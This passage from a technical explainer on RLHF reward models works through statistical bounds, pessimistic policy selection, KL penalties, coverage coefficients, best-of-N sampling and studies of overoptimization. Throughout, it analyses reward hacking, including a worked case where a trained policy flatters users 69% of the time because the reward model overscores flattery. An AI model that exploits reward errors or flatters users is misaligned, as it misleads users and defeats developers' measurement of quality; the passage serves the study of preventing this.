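| Update as large as the programming student's | 3,426 | 20 points | 480,000 |
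| Hypothetical tiny update | 200 | 5 points | 30,000 |

With an update the size of the programming student's, a reward model that misorders 25% of its training pairs would be guaranteed an error below 45%, which is barely better than a coin flip. A useful bound from 30,000 lists would need an update of a few hundred bits. Only experiments can show whether such a small update can turn a language model into a good reward model. The students' results give some reason for optimism, because they learned their tasks by adjusting 3,984 numbers, which suggests that fine-tuning can work in few dimensions even if the texts have many.

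### Testing on fresh prompts

A developer who only wants to know how accurate a finished reward model is can set aside some prompts. Suppose that annotators rank responses to m = 3,000 fresh prompts, drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts, and let the error on each prompt be the share of its pairs that the model misorders. These errors lie between 0 and 1. If the prompts are independent and played no part in choosing the model, Hoeffding's inequality gives

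P(measured error differs from true error by at least t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives t = √(log 40/6,000), or about 2.5 percentage points. If the measured error is 27%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error is between 24.5% and 29.5%. This holds for any network, whatever its size, training method or preference model. The pairs within a list can depend on one another in any way, because each list contributes one number.

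No complexity term is necessary because the model can't have adapted to prompts that had no influence on it. Zhu, Alur and Kang use the same fact when they evaluate their students on a separate set of problems, so their bound doesn't depend on file size. If the developer uses the fresh prompts to choose among k finished models, log(2k/δ) replaces log(2/δ). The margin is then 3.3 points for 20 models and 4.2 for 1,000. But k must include every model that the test results could have led to, so a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model after seeing its score needs new prompts.

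Hoeffding's inequality is often pessimistic here because it allows for the largest possible variation between prompts. If the error has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the normal approximation gives a margin of only 0.7 points. Shared annotators widen the margin. If 40 people each rank 75 of the test lists, and the errors on two lists ranked by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the margin for new annotators is roughly 5.4 points.

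The error rate is easier to bound than the loss. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the logistic loss on one comparison can reach 10, so the same 3,000 prompts give a margin of 0.25 nats. That is more than a third of 0.69 nats, the loss of a model that scores all responses equally. If the network's scores are unbounded, so is the loss, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

For a decision about one finished model, the test set is far better than any bound computed from the training data. The developer must hold out 3,000 rankings from training, a tenth as many as in the running example. The test-set guarantee is equally valid for a model that memorized its training data and one that learned a simple rule, so the developer can't use it to determine why a model works or how much a larger dataset would improve it.

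A training-set bound can answer part of the first question. The compressed mathematics student's file contains about one bit for every 59 training problems, so the student can't have gained its accuracy by storing the answers. The teacher, however, could have reached its higher accuracy partly by memorizing.

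## From accurate rankings to a good policy

A test on 3,000 fresh prompts measures how well a reward model orders responses from the language model whose output the annotators ranked. Training a policy on the reward model then changes the responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the original model flatters the user in a particular way, and the reward model scores such responses 10 higher than it should. The 3,000 test lists contain 18,000 responses, so about two flatter the user in this way. Even if the reward model misorders every pair that includes one of them, its measured error rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

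Policy training usually maximizes the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the original π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. In the best policy for this objective,

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

If β = 1 and all other responses have equal scores, flattering responses go from 0.01% of the output to 69%. The mean squared error of the scores is 0.01 on the original model's responses and 69 on the new policy's. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising like this while the true quality stalls or falls.

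### A failure that more comparisons don't fix

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved bounds on the error of an estimated linear reward over the compared pairs. They also built an example with four responses in which that error goes to zero but the policy still fails. Annotators compare A with B in all but one of n comparisons, and B with C in the last one. They never see D, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted score if B beats C |
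|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The many comparisons of A with B give an accurate estimate of the second feature's weight, which is enough to score D. The first feature's weight depends on the single comparison of B with C. B is worse than C but wins with probability 0.27. If B wins, minimizing the loss pushes the first weight as high as the limit on the weights allows, as in the earlier three-response example. A policy that picks the top-scoring response then chooses A and loses 1.0 compared with D. The last column assumes 30,000 comparisons and ignores the small error in the second weight.

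Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size above one. One step of their proof requires more than 500 comparisons, but a direct calculation gives a loss of at least 0.26 for any number of comparisons. With 30,000 comparisons, the wrong weight adds only 0.014 to the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs.

Their remedy is pessimism. They take all the weight vectors within a distance f of the estimate θ̂, where f is large enough for this set to contain the true weights with high probability. They rate each policy by its expected score under the least favourable weights in the set, which for a linear reward is

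θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − f ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

and choose the policy with the highest rating. Here φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, and Σ is the matrix of compared feature differences from their estimation theorems. Comparisons reveal only score differences, so v sets the point from which to measure them. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data.

In the example, with C as the reference point and f = 0.03, the penalty is about 0.03 for D but 0.03 × √30,000 ≈ 5.2 for A and B, because the data contain only one comparison involving the first feature. The ratings are −3.7 for A, −3.8 for B, 0 for C and 0.07 for D, so the pessimistic policy picks D.

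The guarantee follows from two inequalities. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its rating, which is at least the best policy's rating. The best policy's rating is at most 2fΛ below its true reward, where Λ is the value of ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖ for that policy. The regret is therefore at most 2fΛ. The coverage assumption is that Λ is small, which requires the comparisons to measure the directions in which the best policy departs from v. With d features and a fixed range of scores, the bound shrinks as Λ√(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate. The theorem also holds relative to any other policy that the data cover well, but pessimism gives no way to find an excellent response in a direction that nobody compared.

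For the running example with 1,000 features, f is about 0.137 if the Plackett–Luce model holds. If the best policy's average features differ from v by as much as compared responses typically differ in one direction, then Λ = 1 and the bound is 0.27. For a single prompt, a difference as large as that between two typical compared responses gives Λ = √1,000 ≈ 32 and a bound of 8.7, so the guarantee can be informative only when features are averaged over prompts.

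Zhu and colleagues note that the algorithm may not apply directly to neural networks, and present the KL penalty as an approximate substitute because it keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on. But the substitute is crude. If the original model writes A, B, C and D equally often, the KL penalty treats A and D alike, although the data support a high score for only one of them.

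### Low error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that for a given distribution of training data that covers every option, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But they also show that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

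The case of a single prompt shows where the conditions come from. Let D(y) be the probability of response y in the training data, and let ε be the average absolute error of the scores under D. The regret of a policy that picks the top-scoring response is again at most the sum of the errors on that response and the best one. If every response has probability at least p, this sum is at most ε/p. The bound is useless for language models because there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so p is at most about 10^(−470), and no dataset could make ε small enough to offset this.

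Conversely, a reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a policy with large regret. Suppose the true reward of a response b is 1 below the best, and the reward model is correct everywhere except that it scores b slightly above the best response. Its average error is barely more than D(b), the fraction of the training data that b makes up, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring response has a regret of 1. An average error of 0.001 is therefore compatible with a regret of 1 whenever some response that bad makes up less than about a thousandth of the training data.

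Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from a reference policy, as RLHF does. For the new policy to produce response b half the time, the reward model has to score b about β log(1/π₀(b)) above the rest, where π₀(b) is the probability of b under the reference policy. This extra score grows only logarithmically as b becomes rarer, so its effect on the average error shrinks almost in proportion to π₀(b). With β = 1 and π₀(b) = 0.0001, the extra score is 9.2 and the average error is about 0.001.

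The penalty does give a guarantee if scores are bounded. When they lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, so the average error grows by at most that factor. The factor is 7.4 for β = 0.5, but about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A penalty strong enough to give a useful guarantee also limits how far the policy can shift towards responses that really are better.

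Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, show that with a KL penalty, the regret in the penalized objective is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the learned reward. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 therefore leads to a regret of at most 0.01. The mean is over responses from the best penalized policy for some reward between the true one and the learned one, so a low error on the original model's responses does not guarantee low regret. Their algorithms collect new comparisons from the current policy during training, which keeps the error small on the responses the bound averages over. They note that overoptimization can still occur under a KL penalty when the comparisons are sparse and collected in advance.

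### Three sources of error in a policy's score

A developer who has trained a policy usually knows its average learned reward on a sample of prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference between such a measurement and the policy's true objective. The developer draws n prompts and has the policy write K responses to each. (Here K counts the policy's own unranked responses, known as rollouts.) The developer then averages the learned reward minus β times the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), with the log-ratio clipped to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses can't dominate.

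For a policy chosen without looking at these prompts, and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the sum of three terms with probability at least 1 − δ:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) × (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)));
- reward-shift error: C × √(mean squared error of the learned reward on its training distribution);
- clipping error: β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio.

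The first part of the sampling error, of order 1/√n, comes from the limited number of prompts, and the second, of order 1/√(nK), from the limited number of responses to each. With β = 0.1, τ = 5, δ = 0.05 and 30,000 prompts, the total is 0.034 for one response per prompt and 0.026 for four. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.016 for any K, with no separate term for responses, because each prompt contributes one bounded number, as each ranked list in a test set does.

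The looseness affects Tang and colleagues' recommendation for how many responses, K, to generate per prompt. If preparing a new prompt costs c times as much as generating one more response, the bound is smallest at K = c^(2/3), or four responses for c = 8. Under the simpler bound, one response per prompt is always best. Tang and colleagues also derive a rule from variances, K ≈ √(c × variance within prompts / variance between prompts), which is a better guide because it reflects how much additional responses contribute.

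If the developer uses the sample to choose among M finished policies, a PAC-Bayes version adds log M inside the square roots. For 20 policies, this and a slightly larger confidence term raise 0.034 to 0.046.

The clipping error doesn't shrink with more data. A lower threshold reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error, because it changes the objective more. The sum of the two errors is smallest when the share of log-ratios beyond the threshold equals a target that falls as the sample grows. In the example with one response per prompt, the target is 3.4%.

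### The coverage coefficient

The reward-shift error is the part that concerns overoptimization. Its multiplier, the coverage coefficient C, is the square root of the average squared density ratio over the reward model's training data. The density ratio is the probability of a prompt and response under the new policy divided by their probability in the training data. For the proof, note that the average error under the new policy equals the average over the training data of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most C times the root-mean-square error on that data.

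In the flattery example, C is about 69 and the root-mean-square error on the original responses is 0.1, so the bound is about 6.9. The new policy's average score overstates its true reward by 0.69 × 10 = 6.9, so the bound is nearly exact.

Best-of-N sampling makes a milder example. The original model writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, and let u be the share of the original model's responses that score below a given one. The density ratio is then N u^(N−1), and the average of its square is

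∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1).

For N = 16 this is 16²/31 ≈ 8.3, so C ≈ 2.87. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average score of the selected responses differs from their average true reward by at most about 0.29.

The bound is exact for some reward models here too. Suppose the score overstates the true reward by 0.557 u^15. The error is 0.56 for the highest-scoring responses and about 0.00002 for the median one, with a root-mean-square of 0.1. Selection raises the average error to 0.29. A constant error of 0.1 would stay at 0.1 after selection and would not affect which response is selected.

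Regret relative to the truly best of the same sixteen responses can be twice as large. It is at most the overstatement for the selected response plus the understatement for the best one, or 0.57 in total. The bound also worsens quickly with N. At N = 200, C reaches 10, and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives a vacuous bound for a reward between 0 and 1. For any policy, C is at least e^(KL/2), so the bound is also vacuous at that error once the policy's KL divergence from the training distribution exceeds 4.6 nats.

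This bound requires the error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge one typically can't observe from preference labels. One can estimate it if the Plackett–Luce model holds and the reward is linear. In the running example, the error of 0.137 in score differences corresponds to 0.137/√2 ≈ 0.10 per response, if the compared responses are independent draws and one ignores errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. If annotators have cyclic preferences, there is no true reward to compare with.

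### Win rate instead of reward

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use only the true reward's ordering of responses, not its scale. They measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response is better than one from the original model, and the reward model by the share of response pairs from the original model that it misorders. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal under these definitions.

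A short calculation shows why N matters. According to the learned scores, the selected response beats a fresh one with probability N/(N + 1). Selection makes no response more than N times as likely, so if the reward model misorders a share ε of pairs, the true win rate is at least

N/(N + 1) − Nε.

With ε = 1%, the best choice is N = 9, which guarantees a win rate of 81%. With ε = 5%, the best choices are N = 3 and N = 4, which each guarantee 60%. With N = 16 and ε = 5%, the guarantee is only 14%, worse than not selecting at all. Here ε measures errors against the true order, not a reward model's disagreement with noisy human labels.

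A reward model that misorders few pairs can still lead to a policy with low expected reward, as Sriraman and Block also show. Suppose a disastrous response makes up 1% of the original model's output and the reward model gives it the highest score. It appears in only about 2% of pairs, but best-of-16 sampling selects it about 15% of the time. If the other selections are good, this has little effect on the win rate, but the loss in expected reward grows with how bad the response is.

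*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures coverage by the average squared density ratio, up to a constant factor. According to Sriraman and Block, the paper shows that plain best-of-N is suboptimal for expected reward when one knows only the reward model's mean squared error, and that a version penalizing unlikely responses does better in theory. In the paper's experiments, however, well-tuned plain best-of-N mostly matched or beat the penalized version. Sriraman and Block propose another penalty, under which the guaranteed win rate doesn't fall as N grows.

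### Generalizing from training prompts

The policy can also overfit its training prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, isolate this problem by assuming that training uses the true reward. They use algorithmic stability in their analysis. If replacing one training prompt hardly changes how the trained policy performs on any prompt, its performance on the training prompts is a reliable guide to its performance on new ones.

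They assume a linear reward and the exponential form of policy given above, so a single weight vector is optimal for every prompt. A limited sample of prompts can therefore leave the weights undetermined in some directions, but no other weights can do better on it than the optimal ones. Their feature-coverage condition requires that, for n training prompts, the part of any response's feature vector outside the directions seen in training has length at most of order 1/n. The regret then falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with no direct dependence on the number of features.

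The condition is strong because it must hold for every possible prompt. It fails in the earlier example with 30,000 topics, because the features of topics missing from the sample lie entirely outside the directions seen in training. Li and colleagues also assume that no prompt has more possible responses than there are features, which excludes ordinary text generation.

The paper extends the result to gradient methods, but the number of steps is impractical. Full-batch gradient ascent needs about n² steps to match the 1/√n rate, and the stochastic version needs about n⁴. For 30,000 prompts, that is about 900 million and 8 × 10^23 steps, respectively. The paper's simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agree with the predicted rates. The analysis doesn't include a learned reward, so any reward-shift error would have to be added to the bound.

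### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer can reduce the reward-shift error by making the reward model more accurate on the new policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and weight each one by how much likelier the new policy is to produce the two responses:

weight = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / (π₀(y_w|x) π₀(y_l|x)).

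With these weights, the expected training loss equals the loss on comparisons of the new policy's responses. The bound for weighted training is the ordinary bound multiplied by the largest possible weight, W. If the new policy is best-of-16, each response can become 16 times as likely. Each comparison involves two responses, so W = 16² = 256, and the earlier bound of 0.08 for 30,000 pairs becomes about 20, although no loss can exceed 2.13. Using the average squared weight instead is less pessimistic, but the 30,000 comparisons are still equivalent to only about 440 unweighted ones.

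Large weights make the estimate unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language-model experiments. A pair that is a million times more likely under the new policy then counts only about 1.4% more than it would without weighting, so the training is close to unweighted. The theorem doesn't cover these flattened weights.

The method nevertheless improved the policies. On a summarization task, with a large reward model providing the labels and judgements in place of people, three rounds raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 80.5% to 89.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judgements instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

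Much of the gain probably came from another change, which made the KL penalty measure distance from the latest policy after each round instead of from the original one. In a comparison with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Making the weights up to 30 times less flat didn't improve the results. The experiments support training in stages but are weak evidence for importance weighting.

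### Reward models under optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard experiment in 2023. A large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of people, a smaller proxy is trained on those labels, and the gold model scores policies trained on the proxy. They found that the gold reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declines, but found no simple rule for how this depends on the amount of data.

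Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of κ nats, the gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, κ).

The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most κ nats can gain at most √(2κ) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget above about log 2M therefore can't raise the gain, so the budget should grow in proportion to log M.

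Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If the rule holds, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only about 11%. However, their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, so the results provide little evidence about datasets with one ranking for each of many prompts.

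The location of a reward model's errors can matter more than their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of optimization in a small model with two flawed reward functions, each of which overstates the true reward by at most 0.9. With the first, which overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimization strengthens. With the second, which overrates a common output, the true reward falls from the start. A test on the original model's responses would easily detect the second flaw but could miss the first.

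Experiments with language models show the same divergence between score and quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), best-of-N selection with N up to 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the original model, gave the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model the highest scores of the three reward models compared but the lowest gold reward. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning took at most 200 steps in every iteration to over-optimize a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores, while a proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

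Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to which reward model will produce a good policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar results on standard benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the other collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark predicted which reward model would produce the better policy much less reliably than accuracy on the policy's training prompts did.

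A developer can check the finished policy without the reward model by having people compare the policy's responses with the original model's on 3,000 fresh prompts. If the judgements are independent, this estimates the win rate with the same margin of 2.5 percentage points as the accuracy test. However, each policy tested this way needs new human labels, which is the work a reward model was meant to avoid.
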